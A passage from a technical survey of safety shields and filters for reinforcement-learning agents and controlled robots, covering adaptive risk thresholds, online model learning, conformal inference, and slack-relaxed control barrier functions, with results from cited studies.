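The table shows results for the agent trained only for reward, under the middle of the three limits in each benchmark. Each cell gives the probability of a violation and, in brackets, the share of the agent's choices that the shield permitted. The incremental shield used a log of one million steps.

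| Benchmark | Limit p | No shield | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.101 (21%) | 0.000 (2%) | 0.100 (20%) |
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.161 (about 100%) | 0.000 (77%) | 0.050 (85%) |
| Small drone task | 0.05 | 0.240 | 0.234 (81%) | 0.000 (21%) | 0.050 (26%) |
| Large drone task | 0.05 | 0.912 | 0.052 (26%) | 0.000 (16%) | 0.050 (26%) |

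With the incremental shield, the violation probability was almost exactly at the limit in all four benchmarks, as one would expect with an agent that ignores safety. At these limits, the shield permitted modestly more choices than it would have by allowing only the safest actions. The gain was much larger in the large drone task with p = 0.2, where it permitted 74% of choices instead of 16%, with a violation probability of 0.200. The optimistic shield allowed violations in 58.6% of runs in the same setting.

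The optimistic results come from simulated episodes of 50 steps, while the unshielded and incremental results come from exact calculations. This difference probably explains why the optimistic shield appears to have cut violations by two thirds in the power-management row, even though it permitted practically every choice.

A log helps only if the agent meets the same situations again. For an agent that chose at random in the small drone task, the incremental shield permitted 72% of choices, no more than a shield that tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues also tested a memoryless version, which generalises by ignoring how the agent reached a state. The memoryless version permitted 99% of choices for a random agent in power management with p = 0.05, compared with 84% for the version with memory. But for the reward-seeking agent in the small drone task with p = 0.2, it permitted 24%, compared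 with 66% for the version with memory.

The shield can also start without a log and learn from its own runs if it updates only between episodes. Updating after every step would be unsafe. In the room example, when the robot is in the left room, the shield would add the left shortcut and the robot would take it at once. The same would happen with the right shortcut in the right room. Each update looks safe on its own, but together they permit the policy that always causes a violation.

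The memoryless version resembles a permissive controller, which fixes a set of allowed actions for each state so that every policy choosing from these sets meets the specification. *Robust Permissive Controller Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) computes such sets for models with uncertain probabilities. At the junction with p = 0.05, such a controller can allow the aisle but cannot also allow creeping, because a policy that always creeps would raise the worst-case risk of the run to 0.058. A budget shield can permit creeping in up to 43% of visits because it limits how often the agent creeps.

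## Changing the threshold or updating the model during operation

A violation budget lets the robot leave the junction with the same risk limit and data. The designer could instead raise the limit, accept weaker evidence or collect more evidence. Papers on shielding call all of these "adaptive", but each affects the guarantee differently. Jansen and colleagues use the word in another sense, for a threshold that depends on the safest action in each state.

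### Three changes at the junction

| Change | Option admitted | What the shield can guarantee for it |
|---|---|---|
| Raise θ from 0.05 to 0.10 | Aisle | Risk of at most 0.10, with 95% confidence |
| Lower the confidence from 95% to 57% | Creep | Risk of at most 0.05, with 57% confidence |
| Run 42 more trials of creeping without a failure | Creep | Risk of at most 0.05, with 95% confidence |

Raising θ allows the aisle, which failed in 7% of its trials. If the designer raises θ everywhere, the shield also allows riskier actions in every other state. Ten actions that each have a 0.10 chance of immediate failure give a 0.65 chance of at least one failure, compared with 0.40 for ten actions at the old threshold of 0.05.

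Lowering the confidence level admits creeping, whose interval is wide only because it has had few trials. It would never admit the aisle, because the aisle's observed failure rate is already above 0.05. Lowering the confidence level also increases the chance of error. If creeping failed 5% of the time, there would still be a 21% chance of seeing no failures in thirty trials.

Running more trials leaves the guarantee unchanged, but some of them may fail. After one failure, creeping would need 110 trials in total instead of 72. A designer who extends the series after seeing the failure also needs a confidence sequence.

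### Learning the model while the shield is in use

Brorholt and colleagues keep θ fixed and let the data accumulate. Their agent has no simulator that it can set to any state it likes, so it has to gather data by acting, and violations during training count as real harm. The designer supplies the transition graph, and the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the counts so far.
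2. Compute a new shield from the estimate.
3. Run 1,000 training episodes with this shield, adding every observed transition to the counts.

The agent learns its policy with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that stores an estimated value for each action in each state. At each step, with probability 0.05, the agent takes a random action from all available actions, including those the shield blocks.

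Brorholt and colleagues compare three ways of estimating the model. One uses smoothed point estimates, and another puts Hoeffding intervals around them. The third, called linearly updating intervals, computes each new bound as a weighted average of the old bound and the observed frequency. For an outcome that occurred k times in N trials,

new upper bound = (n × old upper bound + k) / (n + N)

The lower bound follows the same rule. The weight n is 10 when the observed frequencies agree with the old bounds and 5 when they conflict, so the bounds move faster when the data contradict them. Thirty trials of creeping without a failure lower the upper bound from 1 to 10/40 = 0.25, and 190 trials would lower it to 0.05. The Hoeffding method needs 2,120 trials to reach the same bound when 1,000 intervals share an error probability of 0.05. Unlike the Hoeffding intervals, the linearly updating ones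 have no statistical guarantee.

The default configuration was a robust shield with linearly updating intervals, θ = 0.05, κ = 0.01 and a horizon of 100 steps. The study covered 21 configurations in five environments, with 100 repetitions of each run. The last two columns of the table give the probability that the final policy produces an unsafe run:

| Environment | States | Task | No shield | Default shield |
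|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 1,665 | Keep a vertical distance from a plane that changes altitude at random | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Antlion | 400 | Walk around a predator to a goal | 9.0% | 4.5% |
| Sinkholes | 400 | Reach one of several goals without falling into a hole | 3.7% | 3.6% |
| Crossroads | 202 | Choose between a safe road and a dangerous one with more reward | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gravity | 2,000 | Visit checkpoints near a gravity well without crashing | 99.2% | 3.9% |

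The unshielded agent received a penalty for every violation, but in the gravity environment the checkpoint rewards outweighed the penalties. The shield prevented nearly all of these crashes, but the average reward, excluding penalties, fell from 30.35 without a shield to 8.27 with the default one. A shield computed from the true probabilities allowed a reward of 19.86 with a 4.5% chance of an unsafe run, which is about as safe as the default shield. Not knowing the probabilities therefore reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of safety.

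In the aircraft environment, the final policy was slightly less safe with the shield than without it, and its risk was above θ. In the other four environments, the shield used the threshold test instead of the least-risky fallback for most decisions after one or two updates. In the aircraft environment, it kept using the fallback because the other plane's random movements take more data to learn than stationary obstacles.

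### When the shield blocks the trials it needs

All three estimation methods converge to the true probabilities if the agent tries every transition often enough. A shield can prevent this by blocking an action because there is too little data about it. In the aircraft environment, for example, the shield kept the agent on its first, imperfect route.

At the junction, the fallback with κ = 0.01 sends the robot down the aisle. At the aisle's observed failure rate, the robot would fail about three times in 42 trips. If every failure rate for creeping was equally plausible before the first thirty trials, 42 trials of creeping would lead to only 1.3 failures on average. The shield therefore blocks trials that would probably do less harm than the action it requires.

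The robot can escape this trap by taking random actions that bypass the shield, but this is slow and dangerous. It reaches the junction in half of its runs. If it picks one of the three options at random in 5% of its visits, it creeps by chance once in 60 visits and needs about 5,000 runs to collect 42 trials. In those runs it also takes the ramp about 42 times, which causes about six failures at the observed rate. A 100-step run has a 99.4% chance of including at least one random action, so θ does not limit the risk of a training run. The percentages in the table describe the final policy, which no longer takes random actions.

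Brorholt and colleagues also tried drawing random actions only from the permitted set. The agent then generally stopped trying new actions once the shield had found one acceptable route. This made no significant difference in some environments, but in the antlion and gravity environments the agent missed better routes. They suggest improving the method by directing exploration towards states and actions with little data. If the robot used all its random choices at the junction for creeping, it would need about 1,700 runs for the 42 trials and would never take the ramp.

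An optimistic shield mostly avoids the trap because it permits an action until the data show it to be dangerous. In the aircraft environment, this let the agent explore beyond its first route. However, the agent may have to fail several times before the shield blocks an action. Brorholt and colleagues propose starting with an optimistic shield and gradually making the threshold stricter, but they have not tested this.

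### Horizon and update interval

With the same θ, a longer horizon makes the shield stricter because the tolerated risk has to cover more steps. In the gravity environment, a horizon of 6 steps gave a 47.1% chance of an unsafe run and an average reward of 24.61. At 100 steps, the chance fell to 4.0% and the reward to 8.27, and at 200 steps they fell to 1.5% and 1.24. Runs in the aircraft environment end after 20 steps, so longer horizons made no difference.

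The interval between updates had less predictable effects. The table again gives the probability of an unsafe run under the final policy:

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 12.9% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| 500 | 10.5% | 11.0% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 2,000 | 7.0% | 4.0% | 3.6% | 8.2% |

In the aircraft and antlion environments, more frequent updates made the policy less safe. A likely reason is that the agent explores most freely before the first update, when the fallback permits most actions for lack of data. An early first update ends this phase and bases the next shield on few observations, which can restrict the agent to a poor route.

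In the gravity environment, early updates instead kept the agent away from the well. With an update every 250 episodes, it never crashed, but its average reward was −2.32. Each update can also disrupt learning. After the first update, rewards dropped in three of the five environments because the new shield permitted very different actions, and the policy had to adjust.

### Changing the threshold after violations

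*Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) adjusts the threshold according to how often the agent has recently failed. Its shield, ADVICE, needs no model of the environment. The agent first runs without a shield for 1,000 episodes. ADVICE records examples of safe and unsafe actions, with the states in which the agent took them, and a neural network learns to place similar examples close together.

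To judge a new action, ADVICE finds its five nearest neighbours among the recorded examples. It permits the action if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4 and can range from 3 to 5. After each episode, ADVICE compares the share of violations in the last 3 episodes, μᵣ, with the share in the last 25, μ_d:

K rises by 1 if μᵣ > μ_d + √(μ_d(1 − μ_d))

K falls by 1 if μᵣ < μ_d − √(μ_d(1 − μ_d))

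With these default settings, the shield becomes stricter much more easily than it relaxes. After 24 episodes without a violation, a single violation gives μᵣ = 0.33, which exceeds the upper limit of 0.24, so K rises. For K to fall, μ_d must exceed 0.5, because otherwise the lower limit is zero or negative. This means more than half of the last 25 episodes must have ended in a violation, which is most likely just after the unshielded phase.

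A stricter threshold can also reduce protection. When ADVICE rejects the agent's action, it searches a grid of alternatives for a replacement, and if none passes, it permits the original action. If the original action has no safe neighbours and the best alternative has four, ADVICE uses the alternative with K = 4. With K = 5, the alternative no longer passes, so ADVICE permits the original action. The least-risky fallback would choose the alternative in both cases.

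Bethell and colleagues tested ADVICE on simulated robot cars that had to complete tasks among obstacles, with five runs per task. ADVICE roughly halved violations compared with other methods for safe exploration. Even counting the 1,000 unshielded episodes, it had fewer violations than a method that penalised violations from the first episode. ADVICE does not give the designer a limit on risk, because K is a number of neighbours and does not correspond to a particular failure probability.

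### Adjusting the error level after each miss

Adaptive conformal inference changes the level of confidence during operation. At each step, the filter makes a prediction with an error margin, and a "miss" occurs when the actual error turns out to be larger than the margin. The margin is the (1 − αₜ) quantile of past errors, so a smaller αₜ gives a wider margin. After each observation, the algorithm updates

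αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

where α is the target miss rate, λ is the step size, and errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a correct prediction raises it by 0.01. After five misses in a row from the starting value of 0.2, αₜ reaches zero and the margin becomes infinite.

The method guarantees that over T steps the average miss rate differs from α by at most

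(max(α, 1 − α) + λ) / (λT)

This holds regardless of how the errors arise, even if the environment changes. With the same settings, the difference is at most 17/T, so the average miss rate is at most 0.217 over 1,000 steps and 0.37 over 100 steps. For runs of 21 steps or fewer, the bound on the miss rate exceeds 1, so it is uninformative.

A long-run average error rate does not bound the risk of the next step. Suppose a robot spends 50 of its 1,000 steps close to an obstacle, and its margin is too small in all of those steps but large enough in the rest. Its average miss rate is 0.05, well below the target of 0.2, but it may still have hit the obstacle.

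*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to a filter called ACoFi. A neural network estimates a safety value for each action. A negative value means that failure is predicted even if the robot acts as safely as it can afterwards. After each step, ACoFi calculates a new value from the next observation and, if the first estimate was too high, counts the difference as an error. As these errors grow, ACoFi requires a higher value for the task policy's actions. If an action falls short, ACoFi switches to the action with the highest estimated value.

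ACoFi therefore always has an action to take, but no guarantee about that action's safety. As with the least-risky fallback at κ = 0, the action is only the best one according to the model. Adapting the threshold changes when the switch happens.

In one test, a simulated car had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images, and each run lasted 1,000 steps:

| Controller | Steps with an unsafe estimate | Goals reached |
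|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 287.2 | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 1.16 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.5 | 54.1 | 0.96 |
| ACoFi, α = 0.1 | 19.9 | 0.80 |

ACoFi with α = 0.1 had one-seventh as many unsafe steps as the fixed threshold and reached about 30% fewer goals. Unsafe steps are counted from the same learned safety values that the filter uses, not from collisions. The long-run guarantee of Huriot and colleagues also concerns those values, so they call it a soft guarantee.

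An error that affects both estimates in the same way can go unnoticed. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps because the learned values still agreed with one another, so the threshold did not adapt and the car crashed.

The paper's own filter measures its prediction error by comparing the predicted state with the state inferred from the next camera image. It uses the size of this error to define a region around the next prediction, then evaluates the proposed action by the worst safety value in that region. In the slippery zone, the prediction error rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time.

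Cao and Bansal also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The 480 runs replayed recorded movements, half of which had originally failed. With images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing throws as the best competing filter. It took about 40 milliseconds per decision, more than twice as long as the other filters but within the 67 milliseconds available.

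The formal result is much weaker than these experiments might suggest. Cao and Bansal used 30 calibration runs to choose the limit on the size of the filter's region. With their hardware settings, the theorem guarantees, with 75% probability, an average miss rate of at most 0.45 plus the term that shrinks with T. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may stop being true once the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal state that their method gives no formal safety guarantee.

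When a filter predicts several steps ahead, it can measure a prediction's error only after those steps have passed. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) handles this delay by keeping several thresholds and updating each one when its result arrives. The guarantee is still for long-run coverage.

### A fixed error budget for new data

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, keep the tolerated risk constant and let only the bounds on the model change. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. A command u produces an actual acceleration of k·u + c, where k and c are unknown constants. If the strongest braking command is B, the train can count on a deceleration of

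(lower bound on k) × B − (upper bound on c)

Suppose the train travels at 30 m/s and B is 1 m/s². With k at least 0.6 and c at most 0.1, the guaranteed deceleration is 0.5 m/s² and the train needs 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise the lower bound on k to 0.9 and reduce the upper bound on c to 0.05, it needs about 529 metres. The shield can then let the train accelerate in places where it previously had to brake.

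The designer proves in advance that at least one action is available in every state that meets the shield's safety condition. For the train, this action is full braking. A further proof shows that tighter bounds never turn a safe state into an unsafe one. New data therefore cannot leave the train without a permitted action if the bounds are correct and the train starts in a safe state. If the initial bounds include the possibility that the brakes have no effect, the condition fails before departure.

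Each new bound has a small probability of being wrong, which the shield subtracts from an error budget for the whole run. With a budget of 10⁻⁶ and an error probability of 10⁻⁸ per bound, the shield can compute 100 bounds. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average of n measurements then needs a margin of about 5.6σ/√n. Once the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the existing ones remain valid. Feng and colleagues prove that the whole run, however long, is safe with a probability of at least 1 minus the initial budget.

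The proof requires the agent to choose which measurements to combine without seeing their values, and to use each measurement only once. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the favourable ones. The environment must also conform to the model. If the unknown quantity varies along the track, as the slope does, a measurement becomes less informative as the train moves away, and the designer has to know how quickly the slope can change.

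### Collecting data before the brakes are needed

A control barrier filter with learned dynamics can have the same problem as the shield at the junction. The robot does not need to brake while it is far from the wall, so the filter learns little about braking. By the time the robot needs to brake, the filter's estimate of braking's effect may be so uncertain that no input satisfies the constraint.

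In *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022) prevent this by collecting data early. At every step, their controller calculates λ, the eigenvalue from their earlier feasibility condition. This eigenvalue is negative if a large enough input in some direction satisfies the constraint. When λ rises to a chosen value just below zero, the controller applies an input in that direction, measures the response and adds it to the data. For a car, this means braking briefly while the vehicle in front is still far away. The controller also takes measurements at regular intervals to improve its performance.

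Castañeda and colleagues prove that the system stays in its safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the error probability of the learned model. The proof requires λ to be negative at the start, so the designer needs a reasonable initial model or a few data points. It also assumes the barrier function is valid for the real system and that the input always affects it. They tested the method on a simulated cruise control that started without data, at 20 m/s and 100 metres behind another car. The region where λ was negative grew as the controller collected measurements.

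The method has no actuator limit, and its proof relies on sufficiently large inputs. For the braking robot, λ is φ² − 1, where φ is the uncertain fraction of the braking effect, so the controller may wait until φ approaches 1 before it tests the brakes. This is too late if braking is limited to 2 m/s². At the edge of the safe region, the constraint also includes a margin of 0.3 m/s² for unknown slopes and friction, and full braking only just satisfies it at φ = 0.2, where √(0.3² + (0.2 × 2)²) = 2 − 1.5. A real robot therefore needs a stricter trigger based on what its actuators can deliver.

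The delivery robot could also practise creeping in advance, in an empty part of the depot where a failure does little damage. Those trials would count towards the 72 only if creeping fails as often there as at the junction.

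## Relaxing constraints and recovering in continuous control

Early measurements can show how well a robot's brakes work but cannot make them stronger, so there may still be no input that satisfies the safety filter's constraint. The motors need a command even then. The filter can accept a violation and keep it as small as possible, or continue with a plan that it checked earlier.

### A slack variable in the barrier constraint

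A slack variable s, which cannot be negative, relaxes the barrier constraint to

worst-case rate of change of h ≥ −αh − s

A large enough s always satisfies this, so the filter always has a solution. In the braking example at h = 0, with a speed of 1 m/s and disturbances of up to 0.6 m/s², the original constraint requires 2.1 m/s² of braking and the robot can supply only 2. With slack, the requirement becomes

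braking ≥ 2.1 − 1.5s

The smallest slack is therefore 0.1/1.5 = 0.067 m/s, which is the rate at which h falls under full braking and the worst disturbance. If that disturbance persists, the robot hits the wall at 0.26 m/s.

The robot can avoid a crash even when the slack is positive. At h = 0.04 m, the smallest slack is 0.027 m/s, but full braking still stops the robot in time.

Some filters have a solution without slack. *Nested Field-of-View Barriers for Teleoperated Multi-Robot Relay Chains* (2026) models robots that can stop instantly, and stopping satisfies every constraint wherever the barriers are non-negative. Slack in that filter only changes how the robots behave. A robot that must keep a moving evader in view does need slack, because the evader can reduce the barrier's value while the robot stands still.

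### How the penalty weight causes needless violations

The simplest filter chooses the input u and the slack together. If the policy proposes u_p, the filter minimises

(u − u_p)² + ρs²

where ρ is the penalty weight. *Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) interprets this kind of objective geometrically, as the squared length of a vector that combines the weighted input change with the weighted slack. The filter can shorten the vector by accepting more slack in exchange for a smaller input change, even when it could have avoided slack altogether.

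Suppose the policy proposes to coast at h = 0. Braking at 1.9 m/s² satisfies the original constraint when disturbances are at most 0.4 m/s², but no input satisfies it when they can reach 0.6 m/s².

| Method | Braking, w = 0.4 | Slack, w = 0.4 | Braking, w = 0.6 | Slack, w = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty, ρ = 1 | 0.58 m/s² | 0.88 m/s | 0.65 m/s² | 0.97 m/s |
| Penalty, ρ = 10 | 1.55 m/s² | 0.23 m/s | 1.71 m/s² | 0.26 m/s |
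| Penalty, ρ = 100 | 1.86 m/s² | 0.03 m/s | 2.00 m/s² | 0.067 m/s |
| Smallest slack first | 1.90 m/s² | 0 | 2.00 m/s² | 0.067 m/s |

For w = 0.4, every violation in the table is needless. The filter also brakes less when the policy proposes a more dangerous action. If the policy proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² instead of coasting, for example, the filter with ρ = 10 brakes at only 1.18 m/s², because braking harder would change the proposal more.

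A penalty proportional to s instead of s² removes the needless slack if its weight is large enough. For w = 0.4, the weight must be at least 5.7 when the policy proposes to coast and 11.7 when it proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², so the designer has to choose a weight large enough for the worst proposal.

Solving two problems in sequence avoids having to choose a weight. The filter first finds the smallest slack that any input within the actuator limits can achieve. It then fixes that slack and finds the input closest to the proposal. If the original constraint has a solution, the smallest slack is 0 and the result is the same as without slack.

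### When several constraints conflict

With more than one constraint, "smallest slack" is ambiguous. In Fikri's balancing robot, two constraints required at least 0.758 N·m of torque in opposite directions at the same time, so their slacks must add up to at least 1.516 N·m. Minimising the sum of the squared slacks gives 0.758 each and zero torque. If one square is weighted three times as heavily, that constraint's slack falls to 0.379 and the other's rises to 1.137. Minimising the plain sum does not determine the torque, because every torque between the two required values gives the same total.

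*A Control Co-Design Framework to Achieve Solution Feasibility* (2026), on energy systems, warns that weights chosen haphazardly can cause violations of several limits or a very large violation of one. A strict order of priority is an alternative. *Augmented Lagrangian methods for convex optimization with priority constraints* (2026) defines a solution that first minimises violation of the priority constraints, then violation of the other constraints, and then the objective. A designer could use this order to protect a robot's tilt limits before its position limits.

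### Finding the smallest slacks over a whole plan

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, minimise slack over a predicted trajectory, because minimising it at one instant does not ensure that the robot later returns to safety. They start from a predictive safety filter, which approves an input only if an N-step plan can follow it, satisfy all constraints and end in a terminal safe region. In that region, a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. An unexpected push can leave the system in a state from which no such plan exists.

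Their filter repeats four steps:

1. Measure the current state and obtain the policy's proposed input.
2. Predict trajectories of N steps and find the smallest weighted total of slacks that any of them needs.
3. Fix those slacks and find a trajectory within them whose first input is as close as possible to the proposal.
4. Apply that first input.

The minimum in step 2 is

h_PB(x) = smallest value of α_f·ξ_N + Σ‖ξᵢ‖, summed over i = 0, …, N − 1

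subject to c(xᵢ) ≤ −Δᵢ + ξᵢ and h_f(x_N) ≤ ξ_N

Here xᵢ is the predicted state after i steps, ξᵢ is its slack, and c(x) ≤ 0 expresses the original constraints. The terminal barrier function h_f is zero or negative in the terminal region, which is the opposite of the sign convention in the braking example. The weight α_f applies to the slack at the end of the plan. Actuator limits have no slack because they are physical. Step 2 depends only on the current state, so it can run while the policy is computing its proposal.

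The tightening Δᵢ starts at 0 and grows along the plan. Suppose a car is inside its lane now, but even its best plan leaves the lane by 5 cm three steps from now. Without tightening, the total slack is 5 cm now and still 5 cm after one step, so it doesn't show progress towards recovery. With a tightening of 1 cm per step, the same overshoot counts as 8 cm now, 7 cm after one step, 6 cm after two and 5 cm when it occurs, and then disappears from the total.

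If the plan ends outside the terminal region, tightening alone does not help, but the terminal barrier function guarantees that some input brings the final state closer to the region. A large enough α_f makes this improvement outweigh any new violation at the end of the plan.

### What the proof guarantees

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that h_PB is a control barrier function. States with h_PB = 0 form the safe set, and a system that starts there stays there. If the system starts in a larger region around the safe set, where h_PB is at most a known limit, the slacks converge to zero and the system returns to the safe set.

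This result requires continuous dynamics, a valid terminal barrier function, a large enough α_f, and no further disturbances after the one that caused the violation. It does not bound how long the return takes or guarantee that the violation stays below a preset limit along the way. Outside the larger region, the filter still computes an input, but the proof no longer guarantees recovery.

*Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) extends the analysis to continuing disturbances. If the disturbances are small enough to keep the system in the larger region, the system converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set whose size depends on the size of the disturbances. A robot in steady wind may therefore remain slightly outside the safe set.

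### Simulated recoveries and computing times

The 2021 experiments simulated two systems. The first was an unstable linear system with two state variables, each limited to between −1 and 1, and a 20-step plan that tightened these limits to ±0.905. The second was a car that had to stay within 2 metres of a centre line, with a 50-step plan covering 2.5 seconds. Wabersich and Zeilinger started both systems at the edge of the region covered by the proof, well outside the constraints, and every run returned to the safe set.

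Solving two planning problems at every step is slow. In *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks*, Didier, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to estimate h_PB, using about 11 million states for which they had already computed it. At run time, their filter looks only one step ahead. It calculates the largest decrease in the estimate that any input can achieve, then picks, from the inputs that achieve it, the one closest to the proposed input. This problem always has a solution, but because the network's estimates contain errors, the proof guarantees a return only to a neighbourhood of the safe set. In their car simulation, networks with large errors failed to bring the car back within its constraints.

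| Study | Simulated system | Time between control steps | Original filter, average | Learned filter, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didier and colleagues | Car | 50 ms | 176.5 ms | 3.0 to 5.3 ms |
| Didier and Zeilinger | Pendulum | 100 ms | 21 ms | 11 ms |
| Didier and Zeilinger | Miniature race car | 20 ms | 500 ms | 0.26 ms to approve an input, 37 ms to override it |

On the computers used, the original filter was too slow for either car, taking at least 72.5 ms per solution for the first. The learned filter was fast enough for the first car, but for the race car it met the 20 ms limit only when it approved the proposal. Overrides, where the filter matters most, took almost twice the limit. The 3.0 ms figure for the first car comes from a version with a hand-tuned rate of decrease, which needs only one optimisation but no longer guarantees that a solution exists.

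The race car drove at 3 m/s among nine obstacles, under a controller that had no information about them. The learned filter kept the car clear of the obstacles from all five starting points. Preparing the training and validation data took 36 hours on 48 processor cores.

The pendulum test also included a filter that penalised slack in a single optimisation. The pendulum started with an angular velocity of 5 rad/s, above its limit of 1.5 rad/s. The filter never brought the pendulum back within its constraints when the penalty was low, but with a high penalty it behaved like the two-stage filter and took 17 ms per step instead of 21. A well-chosen penalty can therefore be enough in practice, although the proof of recovery does not cover it.

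Network errors can also cause unnecessary interventions. The exact h_PB is 0 throughout the safe set, so a small positive error makes a safe state look unsafe. With a deliberately undersized network, interventions inside the safe set were 9.3 times as large as with the exact filter. Didier and Zeilinger reduced this ratio to 3.5 by training the network on negative values inside the safe set. Requiring only a fifth of the largest possible decrease reduced it further, to 1.35.

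### A faster filter on a real motor

Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025), in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, built a faster filter for linear systems and ran it on an electric motor. They start from a convex set of states, chosen so that some input can always keep the system inside it. Their barrier is 1 minus the factor by which this set must be scaled for its boundary to pass through the current state. It is 1 at the centre, 0 on the boundary and negative outside.

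The method surrounds the safe set with a larger one to make recovery possible. From anywhere in the larger set, some input within the actuator limits can bring the system into the safe set in a single step. The filter requires only steady progress, so it always has a solution there without slack. Because the larger set must lie within the physical constraints, the method can restore only a lost safety margin, whereas the 2021 filter can also recover from actual constraint violations. Widening the recovery zone also shrinks the safe set, so the filter intervenes more often in normal operation.

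The motor needed a new command every 150 microseconds. Wabersich and colleagues solved the optimisation in advance for all possible states and proposed inputs, which gave a table of 127 regions with a simple formula for each. Looking up and evaluating the formula took at most 28.04 microseconds. The hardware test did not exercise recovery, because another control loop kept the motor inside the safe set. The evidence for recovery comes from a simulated chain of five inverted pendulums, which returned to the safe set despite random proposed inputs. Computing each step took 3.4 ms on average, with 100 ms available.

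### Replaying the last certified plan

A filter can also handle an infeasible optimisation without relaxing any constraints. The filter in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) stores the last plan that passed all checks and follows it when it cannot find a new one.

Like the predictive controller in the corridor example, their filter tightens the plan's constraints and uses feedback to stay close to the plan:

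input = planned input + K × (actual state − planned state)

A counter records the number of steps since the last successful optimisation. Suppose the plan has 20 steps and the last success was at step 100. If the optimisation fails at step 101, the counter becomes 1 and the filter uses planned input 1, with feedback. If it keeps failing, the filter uses planned input 19 at step 119. At step 120, the plan ends in the terminal region and the terminal controller takes over. Any later success resets the counter to 0.

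The counter starts at 19, so if the first optimisation fails, it rises to 20 and the terminal controller acts immediately. This is safe if the system starts in the terminal region.

The optimisation can fail even when all disturbances stay within the bound. The terminal controller has to keep the system within its constraints, but it may let the system leave the terminal region for a while, and some states along the way may have no 20-step plan back. The old plan remains valid in this case. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the constraints hold at every later step if the system starts in the terminal region or in a state with a valid plan.

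The proof depends on the disturbance bound because the bound determines the plan's safety margin. In the corridor example, disturbances within the 0.02 m bound could not push the error above 0.1 m. If the error is already 0.1 m and a push adds 0.05 m, the new error is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.13 m. A robot following a plan that passes 0.1 m from the wall can then end up 0.03 m beyond the limit. The required correction also rises from 0.03 to 0.039 m per step, which may exceed the capacity the planner reserved.

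If the designer chooses a terminal region that the undisturbed system never has to leave, the optimisation always has a solution while disturbances stay within the bound. A failure therefore means that an assumption was wrong or the solver malfunctioned. If a disturbance exceeded the bound, the old plan's guarantee no longer holds. Minimum-slack planning then works better because it starts from the state the system has reached. Replaying the old plan is still useful if the solver fails or runs out of time, because it needs no new optimisation.

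Wabersich and Zeilinger simulated a mass on a spring with a damper, using a model whose parameters were wrong by 20%. They estimated the error margin from 600 measurements and report that it covers all possible disturbances with probability 0.97. The proposed inputs alone would have violated the constraints within the first few steps, but the filtered system stayed within them.

### The size and the probability of a violation

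Slack measures how large a violation is, so it can distinguish braking from accelerating even when a collision is certain. The least-risky fallback cannot, because risk measures only how likely a violation is. For the braking robot at h = 0 with w = 0.6, the slack is 0.067 m/s under full braking and 2.73 m/s under full acceleration.

The two measures can also favour different actions. Suppose a car must keep a minimum distance from a cyclist and can brake or swerve. The model predicts that braking will leave the car 0.05 m too close, with a standard deviation of 0.02 m. It predicts that swerving will leave the car 0.10 m too close, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m because the tyres' grip is uncertain. If the errors are Gaussian, braking violates the limit with probability 0.99 and swerving with probability 0.58. Minimising the predicted slack therefore selects braking, while minimising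 the probability of violation selects swerving. But swerving has a 1% chance of leaving the car at least 1.26 m too close, compared with 0.10 m for braking.

*Minimization of Constraint Violation Probability in Model Predictive Control* (Brüdigam, Gaßmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that first finds the inputs with the lowest probability of coming too close to an obstacle at the next step, then chooses among them by other goals, such as saving energy. As with the least-risky fallback, such inputs always exist. Brüdigam and colleagues also object that a controller with a fixed risk limit may use all the risk the limit allows, even when a safer input would perform almost as well.

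They minimise the probability for the next step only, because minimising it over several steps would make the controller nearly as cautious as a worst-case one. Their practical algorithm assumes that the obstacle's random motion is equally likely in every direction and that larger deviations are less likely. If this uncertainty is also the same for every input, a larger predicted distance always means a lower collision probability, so ranking inputs by slack gives the same order as ranking them by collision probability while slack is positive. Inputs that pass close to the obstacle and inputs that pass far from it can both have a slack of 0, although their collision probabilities can differ greatly.

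Probabilities are also easier to compare across constraints than slacks, which can have different units. In the 2021 car example, the constraints limit distance from the centre line in metres, heading in radians and speed in metres per second, and the filter combines their slacks in one total. Measuring the heading in degrees would multiply its slack by about 57 and could change which violation the filter accepts.

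## Treating an empty set as evidence that the model is wrong

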